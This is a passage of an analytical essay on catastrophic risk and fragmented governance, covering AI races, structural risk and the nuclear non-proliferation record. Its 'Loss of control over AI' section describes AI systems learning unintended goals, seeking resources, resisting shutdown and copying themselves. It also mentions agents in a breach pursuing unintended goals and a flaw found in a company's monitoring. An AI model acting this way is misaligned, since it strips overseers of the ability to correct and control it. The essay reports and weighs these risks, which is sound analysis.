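AI's place in the table depends on what future models can do and who has them. Type-1 is the most sensitive to how widely an ability spreads. Suppose one person in ten million would kill a city's population if they could. If 10,000 specialists have the means, there is only about a one in 1,000 chance that any of them is such a person, but if 100 million people have the means, about ten of them will be. Ord similarly argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that the rarity of such attacks in the past is little comfort once a thousand times as many people can carry them out. It is not yet known whether current AI models give novices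 this ability.

The types also require different kinds of oversight. An international agency that inspected large data centres could help restrain states and companies, which are the concern in types 2a and 2b, but it would do little about one person with a downloaded model. Stopping that person would require policing inside every country, including those whose governments do not want to cooperate.

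Bostrom therefore argues that the world would need much stronger preventive policing and global governance to become stable against all such vulnerabilities. In one thought experiment, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers respond to suspicious behaviour. Bostrom does not recommend building this system now, and he discusses its dangers.

The main objection is that a government able to stop anyone from secretly building a weapon could also suppress all opposition. If it became a worldwide tyranny, no outside power could remove it. *What is existential security?* explains that Ord counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and a collapse without recovery. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but if a black ball had a 10% chance of ending civilisation, and total surveillance would prevent this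 but had a 12% chance of becoming permanent tyranny, surveillance would be the greater risk.

Controls on a few scarce inputs would avoid much of this problem. The IAEA monitors uranium and plutonium without watching ordinary citizens, and officials can track advanced chips in a similar way. But these controls work only if a dangerous technology needs something scarce, so they would fail against Bostrom's hypothetical bomb made of glass and metal.

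The hypothesis is also very hard to disprove, because it gives no date for the black ball and is therefore compatible with any number of safe decades. A weaker claim, that some technologies are more dangerous without oversight, needs much less evidence and would still justify inspections, though not total surveillance.

### Danger without a culprit

People who discuss AI risks usually divide them into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe added structural risk, which comes from the way a technology changes the situation people and governments face. They worried that explanations based on accidents and misuse focus on the last person or machine in the causal chain and miss the conditions that made the harm likely.

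Suppose two rival states each install a faster missile system, so each has five minutes instead of 15 to judge a warning of attack. The next false alarm will be more dangerous for both, even though neither has misused anything and no equipment has failed. Punishing misuse or fixing faulty software would not give them back the ten minutes, but an agreement to keep the slower systems might, if each could check that the other was complying.

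Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes linear from non-linear paths to harm. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen is linear. A capable model helps an attacker, the attacker releases the pathogen, and people die. Inspectors or companies could try to stop the attack at any step. Structural risks mostly follow non-linear paths, in which events feed back into their own causes, as in an arms race. Chin avoids the term "threat modelling" for this work because it suggests there must be an attacker.

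Two other frameworks divide a catastrophe into parts. Avin and colleagues, in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), look at the critical system that fails (such as food production), the way the harm spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas separate the hazard from people's vulnerability and exposure to it. They argue that researchers pay too much attention to dramatic hazards and too little to the dull weaknesses that let hazards do so much damage.

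A stolen nuclear bomb shows why these divisions are useful. The explosion is the hazard, but the harm would probably spread worldwide only if a government retaliated against the wrong country, or caused a wider war by retaliating against the right one. Reliable methods of tracing the nuclear material would make retaliation against the wrong country less likely. Harm from a stolen AI model can spread without a government's mistake, because thieves can share copies.

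Weak oversight may also lead to catastrophe slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden AI takeover, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken societies until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. A warning about one dangerous model might prevent a takeover, but a hundred moderate harms spread over 20 years might not prompt any warning.

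Structural explanations are too easy to construct after a disaster, because every disaster has background conditions that an analyst can call causes. They are more convincing when the analyst identifies in advance which condition matters and what would happen without it, as in the racing models, where safety is calculated at different levels of enmity.

### The three dangers of an AI race

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that a country racing to build superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war, or see the AI escape human control. They were responding partly to American calls for such a race. In 2024, for example, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches human abilities.

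They argue that weak oversight amplifies a danger that starts with rivalry. A government can stop companies in its own country from undercutting each other on safety by imposing the same rules on all of them, but no authority can do this for the United States and China. They cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed to build general AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore leave some developers out, and the least careful one might cause the disaster.

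They doubt that restrictions could last forever. If researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train AI, someone may eventually be able to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Inspecting large data centres would then provide time to solve the safety problem, but not a permanent solution.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that the United States should race to get well ahead, because it could then use part of its lead to work on safety and negotiate an international agreement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would not attack first, Washington would use its lead for safety, and an American monopoly would not help a dictator at home. The company pauses of 2026 give Aschenbrenner's argument some support, but they were short, and no one knows how long a government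 would wait if it believed world dominance was at stake.

It is also unclear whether the US and Chinese governments are racing. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they note that the United States has at times loosened its chip controls. They fear that talk of a race could start one. If they are right, the danger from competition between governments is less immediate than the word "race" suggests, though companies are competing either way.

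One of their proposals, which needs no inspectors, is for governments to share what they learn about making AI safe. Each has a reason to do so, because no government wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But some AI safety research might also make a rival's models more capable, and governments would be more reluctant to share it.

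### *Converging Risks* and the Doomsday Clock

Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) is a report on how AI interacts with biological, cyber, nuclear and military dangers. It uses a formula common in national security:

*risk* = *threat* × *vulnerability* × *consequence*

Threat covers the people or systems that could do harm, and consequence is the damage that would follow. Weak governance counts as a vulnerability, along with software flaws and fragile infrastructure. AI can raise all three factors. Total risk is their product, so a 10% increase in each would raise it by about 33% (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33).

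Under the formula, better oversight would achieve little where there is no threat, and a great deal where the threat and the possible damage are both large. But the three terms affect each other. A poorly guarded system attracts attackers, so greater vulnerability can also increase the threat. The federation adds that with highly autonomous AI, threat and vulnerability may be hard to tell apart. Poor oversight of a powerful system starts as a vulnerability, but if people lose control of the system, the system itself becomes the threat.

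The report describes three views of AI. In the first it is mostly hype, in the second it is a powerful but manageable technology, and in the third it may become an autonomous power. The report concentrates on the last two. If AI is manageable, weak oversight leads to careless use and gives more people dangerous abilities. Weak oversight could lead to AI systems that nobody can control only if AI can become an autonomous power. The report recommends incident reporting, independent review and crisis communication, which would be useful in either case. It is a policy framework and does not estimate how much any of these measures would reduce the risk.

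On 27 January 2026, nine days before New START expired, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists judged the world to be 85 seconds from midnight on its Doomsday Clock, the closest ever, compared with 89 seconds the year before. It blamed increasingly aggressive behaviour by the major powers and the collapse of international understandings, which it said were undermining cooperation on nuclear weapons, climate change, biotechnology and AI.

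The experts who set the Doomsday Clock have no formula for converting dangers into seconds, so its setting is not a probability, and a move from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight does not mean that the risk rose by 4 or 5%. The setting also combines dangers that differ greatly in speed and severity. Because the Bulletin normally sets the clock once a year, it can miss short crises. The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and did not move during it. It next moved in 1963, to 12 minutes, after the partial test ban treaty.

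The statement is good evidence that a group of experienced specialists considers the loss of cooperation dangerous. It does not independently support the claim that weak oversight causes catastrophes, because the specialists assume this when they set the clock.

### Which catastrophes could humanity recover from?

Researchers use "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. *Extinction of the human species* notes that global catastrophic risk has no single clear definition. Chin's threshold is several million deaths, which the COVID-19 pandemic passed. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is hundreds of times higher, but most of humanity could still survive an event that met it.

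This affects how to compare threat models. *Total existential risk* explains that researchers can rank existential risks by probability alone because they assume all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. They cannot rank recoverable disasters this way. In Ord's formula, a war that killed a billion people but left humanity's long-term prospects intact would add nothing to existential risk, but a government would still have overwhelming reason to prevent it.

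The worst effects of a nuclear war might come from soot. Burning cities could send it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger.

Critics doubt that so much soot would rise so high. In 2018 a team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found no nuclear winter. Supporters of the theory replied that the team had assumed too little fuel in the cities and ended its fire simulation too early. Evidence from oil and forest fires is mixed, and neither kind of fire resembles hundreds of burning cities. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed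 low and had little effect on the world's climate, contrary to some warnings. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 reached the stratosphere and stayed there for months.

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated about an 11% chance that an American-Russian nuclear exchange would cause a severe nuclear winter, taking the published climate research at face value. But extinction would require much more than a severe winter. Even if five billion people died, about three billion would be left. Countries such as Australia and New Zealand could probably still grow enough food for their own people.

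Survivors might not rebuild everything. One of Ord's interviewers at 80,000 Hours raised a similar worry, that if the planet could support only a billion people, they might never develop advanced technology beyond a certain point. Ord answered that the world had already made great progress with a billion people, and that survivors would keep much of today's knowledge. His answer is plausible for a world at peace, but survivors of a nuclear war might be fighting over food.

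Estimates of the existential risk from war are low but very uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. *How bad could a war get?* (Clare and Martin, 2022) cites a rough estimate of just under 1% for an extinction-level war this century. That estimate assumes that wars will keep breaking out at their historical rate of about one every two years. It also extrapolates from past wars to one far larger than any so far, including the Second World War, which killed about 3% of the world's population.

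**Loss of control over AI.** The argument that AI could cause extinction starts with how models are trained. Developers reward a model for what it does, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour, so a model may learn one that nobody intended. Computing power, money and continued operation would help with almost any goal, so a very capable system would have reason to acquire them and to resist being switched off. It would not need to be conscious or hate people to harm them. Rendall and colleagues argue that it might do so by taking resources they need, and by the time people noticed, it might have copied itself to computers around the world.

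Each step is open to doubt. An AI's goals may not conflict with human ones. People may detect a dangerous model while it is still weak enough to stop. Even a highly intelligent system would have to wait for factories, experiments and deliveries, which would slow any takeover. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued against the idea that AI would rapidly improve itself to superhuman levels. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) points out that societies eventually controlled past technological upheavals through new institutions, though he accepts that AI carries some risk of an extreme outcome. He suggests watching whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, or whether harm grows faster than oversight.

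The evidence on power-seeking AI is indirect so far. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The respondents could be wrong, and an AI that seeks power may not gain it. The agents in the Hugging Face breach pursued a goal their developer did not intend, but there is no public evidence that they sought lasting power. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

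If people lost control of a superintelligence, they would be much less likely to recover than after a nuclear war. An AI with conflicting goals could adapt to whatever they tried next, whereas nuclear weapons can't adapt to what survivors do. Ord reasons similarly about disease. He puts the existential risk over a century at one in 10,000 from natural pandemics and one in 30 from engineered ones, largely because someone might design a pathogen to kill everyone, while natural diseases evolve only to spread.

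Some losses of control would be temporary, however. AI agents could kill many people by shutting down hospitals and power grids for a month, and engineers could still be able to remove the agents. Losing an AI race to another country would also be recoverable in most cases. It would be an existential catastrophe only if the winner used its lead to impose a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

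Governments can learn from a disaster they survive, as they did from Chernobyl. But rules to prevent an irreversible loss of control over AI would have to work before the first such event, when there is the least evidence that they are needed. A nuclear war could make it harder to put those rules in place. The surviving governments would be poorer and more suspicious of each other, and they might develop AI with even less oversight than today, which could contribute to human extinction even if humanity survived the war itself.

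## Does the nuclear record show that oversight lowers the risk?

There is fairly good evidence that oversight has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but much weaker evidence that it has prevented a nuclear war. To measure its effect properly, a researcher would have to compare the world since 1970 with one that had no NPT and no inspectors. That is impossible, and the next best method would be to assign countries to the treaty at random. But *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that governments chose whether to join. Those that did not want a bomb had little reason to refuse, so a lower rate of weapons programs among members would not by itself show that the treaty worked.

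Successful deterrence is especially hard to observe. If a leader considers a secret bomb programme but drops the idea for fear of inspectors, there may be no record of it, whereas failures of deterrence tend to become public eventually.

### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. At the time, only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had them. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the total to nine, although dozens of other countries could build a bomb, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* No country has produced a nuclear weapon while under the NPT and its safeguards.

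The gap between nine and 25 probably overstates what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was warning of a danger while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his forecast might have been too high even without the NPT. Some countries also stopped pursuing nuclear weapons before the treaty took effect in 1970. Sweden did serious research on a bomb in the 1950s but wound down the work during the 1960s, partly because of the cost.

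### Do treaties restrain states or select them?

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high compliance with a treaty proves little, because governments mostly sign treaties that require what they would have done anyway. Ireland, for example, campaigned for a non-proliferation treaty from 1958 and has always complied with the NPT, but it never planned to build a bomb. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves governments from what they would do without it. Governments gain more by cheating on a deep treaty, so deep treaties need harsher punishments for cheating.

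Simply comparing treaty members with non-members could be misleading. In an extreme case, 90 countries with no interest in nuclear weapons would all join the treaty, while ten countries that want them would stay out. Every outsider would then pursue a bomb and no member would, even though the treaty had not changed anyone's behaviour.

Some of the treaty's members never wanted a bomb, while others wanted one but joined under pressure from allies or to get help with civilian reactors, and then found that inspections made it harder to build. A new government may regret its predecessor's decision to join but fear that expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. All of these governments have reason to claim that they never wanted a bomb, so researchers cannot tell from a list of members which ones the treaty restrained.

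Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 statistical studies that tested whether NPT membership is associated with less proliferation. Six found that it is, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to address the selection problem by estimating how likely each country was to have ratified the NPT, based on its known characteristics, and matching members with similar non-members. They estimated that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members. Members were also less likely to acquire a weapon.

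Matching works only on characteristics that researchers can observe, and governments that want a bomb try to hide their intentions. Two countries may look alike in the data even though one has a secret reason to stay out of the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but not proof of cause and effect. Few countries have pursued nuclear weapons, and their programmes began and ended in secret, so changing the dates of a few cases can alter the results of such studies.

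Comparing the treaty's members with non-members also differs from comparing a world with the NPT to a world without it. Countries outside the treaty still benefit when their rivals join. If nobody had joined, those outsiders might have felt more threatened and been keener to build bombs, in which case the study understates the treaty's effect. Because nearly every country is now a member, the comparison depends mostly on earlier decades.

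A country without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT promises not to acquire them, accepts inspections, comes under diplomatic pressure and gains access to civilian technology. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate measures the combined effect of all four, so governments cannot use it to judge how much danger to expect when a country stays in the treaty but stops most inspections, as Iran has done.

A treaty can be useful even if it only attracts countries that would have complied anyway. Kaplow (2015) argues that which of several such agreements a government joins can reveal what it wants. For example, if a country joins the NPT but refuses stricter inspections, other governments have a reason to look more closely at it.

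A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme at George Washington University, found that the non-proliferation system discourages countries from starting a weapons programme but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up. This could again be a selection effect, since a government that starts a programme despite the non-proliferation treaty is probably more determined than most.

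### Alliances, sanctions and cost

American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own bombs, and gave the United States a way to put pressure on them. In the mid-1970s South Korea was secretly working on a bomb and trying to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. It gave up the purchase in 1976, after the United States warned that going ahead would endanger the alliance. South Korea had ratified the NPT the year before, also under American pressure, so the treaty's effect is hard to separate from the alliance's.

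Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the NPT worked during the Cold War because the United States and the Soviet Union each restrained its own allies. CSIS thinks this explanation is incomplete, because France, China, Argentina and Brazil joined after the Cold War and the parties made the treaty permanent in 1995. *Durable institution under fire?* credits the treaty with helping to limit the number of nuclear states, but warns that it may weaken as the number of major powers grows. The great powers are also cooperating less. After the failed NPT conference of 2026, Kimball wrote in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that no nuclear-armed states were negotiating limits on their arsenals.

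Sanctions also have successes that are hard to see. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argued that the countries with the most to lose from American sanctions tend not to start a weapons programme. Those that do start one are the best able to withstand sanctions, so sanctions look less effective than they are. Sanctions are only partly a rival explanation for the NPT's success, though, because inspectors' reports help governments identify which countries to punish.

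A country's enemies are often a better guide than its wealth to whether it will try to build a bomb. North Korea and Pakistan built bombs despite being poor, while many rich countries never tried. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) quote Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." But his navy was secretly developing centrifuges at the time, which would have made it easier for Brazil to build a bomb if it changed its mind.

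The treaty probably makes the most difference to governments that are undecided about building a bomb. It can also strengthen domestic opposition to one, since nuclear plant operators may lose foreign fuel and equipment if their government breaks the rules.

### South Africa's disarmament

South Africa built six nuclear weapons outside the NPT and without the IAEA's knowledge. President F. W. de Klerk's government began to dismantle them in 1990, joined the treaty in July 1991 and admitted inspectors that autumn. De Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

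The IAEA's inspectors never saw an intact South African weapon, so they had to work out how much highly enriched uranium the country's plant had made and compare it with what was left. Their first calculation did not balance, so they studied the plant's daily operating records going back to the 1970s. They interviewed staff, visited former weapons sites, and watched workers fill in the shafts that South Africa had drilled for nuclear tests. The IAEA concluded that the amount of uranium South Africa had declared was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

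South Africa disarmed because Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the white minority government was preparing to give up power, not because of oversight. But without inspectors, other governments would have had to take South Africa's word that it had not hidden a seventh bomb. The case also shows that inspectors can reconstruct years of missing history if the host country opens its records and sites, although even then measurement errors at a plant could conceal a small amount of uranium.

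### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards. Inspectors regularly checked the fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb at the same site, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter. One method was electromagnetic separation, which American scientists had used in the Second World War and most experts thought obsolete.

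After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to take the highly enriched uranium out of its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors could stop it. American-led forces began bombing Iraq in January 1991, before it could finish. According to CSIS, arms control experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first nuclear test. It would have needed the reactor fuel to test a bomb that soon, because its own plants had produced very little enriched uranium.

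Safeguards failed to detect Iraq's secret plants because inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared. Inspectors also visited the declared fuel too rarely to be sure of catching a rapid diversion. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and some historians argue that the attack pushed Iraq into a larger, secret programme.

The IAEA's Board responded between 1991 and 1993 by confirming that inspectors had the right and the duty to look for undeclared material. Existing agreements allowed some new methods, such as taking samples from surfaces at declared sites. Other measures needed each country's consent, so the IAEA wrote the Additional Protocol. It requires countries to report on uranium mines, nuclear research and exports of specialised equipment, even where no nuclear material is present, and lets inspectors make some visits with two hours' notice.

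By the end of 2025 the IAEA's Additional Protocol was in force in 144 countries. It is hard to tell how many secret programmes it has prevented, because a government with something to hide can refuse to sign. Syria had not accepted it when Israel bombed a building at Al-Kibar in 2007. The IAEA had largely missed the site, and in 2011 its Board found that Syria had been building an undeclared reactor there.

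In Iraq, inspectors eventually did much better. After the 1991 war, the IAEA oversaw the destruction of the country's nuclear programme, with far greater powers than safeguards normally provide. United Nations inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no evidence of active programmes for weapons of mass destruction, which contradicted American claims. The United States still invaded in March 2003. Accurate information can prevent a war only if leaders believe it and act on it.

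### North Korea leaves the NPT

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not conclude a safeguards agreement until 1992. It told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the inspectors asked to examine two waste sites that might settle the question, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the treaty.

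North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it would have taken effect. In a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new power reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

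Inspectors detected North Korea's deception within months of arriving. Other governments then had more than a decade to act before the country's first nuclear test, but could not agree on how to force it to comply. China opposed strong sanctions, and a war would have exposed millions of South Koreans to North Korean artillery fire.

Oversight still slowed North Korea's weapons program. American officials had estimated that reactors under construction in 1994 could produce enough plutonium for about 30 bombs a year. North Korea stopped building them during the freeze and never finished them. But the freeze let it keep its existing spent fuel, and within months of expelling the inspectors it said it was separating plutonium from that fuel. The NPT allows a country to leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. A government can therefore build up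 its nuclear knowledge and equipment as a member and make a weapon after it leaves.

### Civilian aid can spread weapons

The NPT promises its members help with peaceful nuclear energy, which may undermine its aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Training and equipment for a power programme lower the cost of a weapons programme, so leaders may be more tempted to start one in a crisis.

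India is the best-known example. It made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

Critics pointed out that the causation could run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb may ask for civilian reactors as cover. Fuhrmann's data also include help given before modern safeguards existed. But Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported in 2014 that countries that received the IAEA's own technical aid with the nuclear fuel cycle were also more likely to pursue weapons. Fuhrmann's later study with Lupu suggests that joining the NPT reduces pursuit of weapons on balance. The treaty might reduce it further if members got reactors without the most sensitive technology.

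### Would more nuclear states be safer?

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, doubted that countries should try to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and argued in 1981 that their gradual spread could make the world safer. He reasoned that a government may start a conventional war if it expects to win with acceptable losses, but it cannot expect this against a country that could destroy its cities. Even a few bombs would deter an attack if some were likely to survive a first strike. Waltz pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had never fought each other directly, despite decades of hostility.

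Scott Sagan answered that military organisations, not perfectly rational leaders, look after the weapons. Officers may favour a preventive war before a rival is fully armed, leave weapons vulnerable to attack, or follow routines that lead to accidents. His study of American near misses supports the point about accidents. A new nuclear state might also have weaker safeguards against them and less stable politics. He cited a UN inspector's judgement that Iraq's bomb design was so unstable it might explode if it fell off a desk.

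Sagan and Waltz both found support for their views in the conflict between India and Pakistan. In 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory at Kargil. By most estimates, more than 1,000 people died. Sagan argued that nuclear weapons had failed to prevent the war and may have encouraged it, because Pakistani officers thought their bombs would protect them from a large counterattack. Waltz stressed that the fighting had stayed small. The two countries fought again for four days in May 2025, and that conflict can also support either view.

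Statistical work has not settled the dispute. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that two nuclear-armed countries were less likely to fight a major war but more likely to have smaller clashes. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined his data in 2015 and concluded that they did not reliably show a lower risk of major war. Only a few pairs of nuclear-armed countries have been serious enemies, so one more war could change the results.

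Even if Waltz is right that nuclear weapons make wars rarer, they could still make the world less safe. Suppose, hypothetically, that two rivals without nuclear weapons have a 10% chance per decade of a war that kills 100,000 people, an expected toll of 10,000. If nuclear weapons cut the chance of war to 2%, but one such war in ten kills 10 million people and the rest still kill 100,000, the expected toll rises to about 22,000. Deterrence therefore has to be extremely reliable to make up for the damage when it fails.

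More nuclear states also mean many more possible confrontations. Nine countries form 36 pairs, and the 25 that Kennedy feared would form 300. Most of those pairs would have no serious quarrel, but some would be neighbours with only minutes to judge a warning of attack. This supports Sagan's position, though nobody can calculate how much more dangerous such a world would have been.

### Expert forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe

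Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 "superforecasters" (people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters. They reported the survey in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation.

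The participants also estimated how far six policies would reduce that probability. The table gives the median answers.

| Policy | Reduction in risk, specialists | Reduction in risk, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| National reviews of how a launch could happen by mistake | 20% | 10% |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 7% |
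| Ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests | 10% | 5% |
| An end to the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% |
| A treaty against producing nuclear material for weapons | 9% | 3% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% |

The specialists' six reductions would together cut the risk by about 65% if they were independent. The specialists' lower combined estimate of 50% suggests that they expected some of the policies to prevent the same disasters. They gave the crisis network only a 15% chance of being set up. Sceptics in the survey noted that governments have sometimes ignored existing hotlines and might use a new one to spread false information.

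A smaller group of 25 specialists considered a new US-Russian treaty similar to New START. Their median estimates were that it would reduce the risk by 20% and had a 20% chance of being implemented. These estimates give some support to the value of treaty limits and inspections, but the group was small, and the question did not separate the effects of limits from those of inspections.

None of the six general policies concerned IAEA safeguards. The median participant thought that an American return to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, or a similar agreement, would not change the risk. But the specialists gave Iran a 25% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030 and said that this would raise the risk of catastrophe from 5% overall to 7.5%. These figures imply a risk of about 4.2% without an Iranian bomb. If the bomb itself causes the extra danger, reliably preventing it would lower the overall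 risk by about 0.8 percentage points. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives less than 0.1 points.

Such calculations are rough, because they combine median answers to different questions. The participants may also have thought that Iran would build a bomb only in a world that was already more dangerous. They might not have expected a deal to prevent an Iranian bomb, which would explain why they thought a deal would lower the risk so little.

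Individual forecasts vary enormously. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London during the next month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest, according to figures in Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). A median does not show this disagreement. The forecasts are also hard to check against events. In 2005, security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. None happened, but that doesn't show the estimate was wrong, because the experts also thought an attack was unlikely.

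Most of the institute's participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. They also answered before the bombing of Iran and the end of New START. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, an announcement of a Harvard seminar on the research, still gives the same estimates of 5% and 1%.

In autumn 2025 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, polled strategists and forecasting specialists about the next ten years, and 40% expected another world war, according to its *Welcome to 2036* (2026). That figure is the share of respondents who expected a war, not the probability they gave it. The result also cannot be used to update the 2024 forecasts, because a world war could end without nuclear weapons killing 10 million people.

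## What are the strongest arguments against treating fragmentation as the danger?

Some people who worry about nuclear weapons and AI doubt that fragmented governance is the problem. They argue that several regulators are safer than one, that nuclear lessons do not apply to AI, or that stronger defences would achieve more than restrictions. Others see a powerful international body as a danger in itself, or expect national rules to be enough.

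### Are several regulators safer than one?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied polycentric governance, in which many bodies of different sizes make their own decisions but take account of one another. In the 1970s, reformers wanted to merge small American police forces into large ones. Ostrom's team compared forces serving similar neighbourhoods and found no case in which a large one did better at everyday work such as patrols. Large organisations did better mainly at specialised work, such as running crime laboratories.

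In 2011, Robert Keohane and David Victor defended "regime complexes" for climate change, which are sets of loosely linked agreements with no single body in charge, because governments can adapt them more easily than one comprehensive treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects AI governance to involve some fragmentation whatever governments do. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* favours distributed governance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* warns that anyone hoping for a global system to emerge from summits may wait a long time.

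One reason to prefer several bodies is that a single large one takes years to build. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Large negotiations also tend to produce weaker rules. Negotiators left most legal obligations out of the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval.

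A single body can also fail all at once. Cihon and colleagues warn that if a flagship AI agency failed publicly, governments might lose confidence in better proposals that came later. A group of separate institutions would collapse completely only if all of them failed together.

Several weaker agencies can catch more dangerous AI models than one strong agency if their mistakes are largely independent. Suppose one well-funded agency has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, while three smaller agencies each have a 40% chance. If the small agencies work independently and any of them can stop a release, all three will miss the danger only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But suppose they all rely on the developer's test results, which mislead all three in a quarter of cases, and each agency independently misses 20% of the dangers in the remaining cases. Each agency still misses 40%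 overall, but all three now miss the same danger about 26% of the time, which is worse than the single agency's 20%.

AI regulators are closer to the second case, because most of them depend on what companies choose to show them. More regulators would therefore help less than more sources of evidence. METR and Redwood Research provided such evidence after the Hugging Face breach by finding a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring, although they had no power to make the company fix it.

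Separate bodies can also work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Its parties took nearly three decades to agree to phase them down. But a central authority can be so powerful that it deters action elsewhere. Environmental negotiators, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules.

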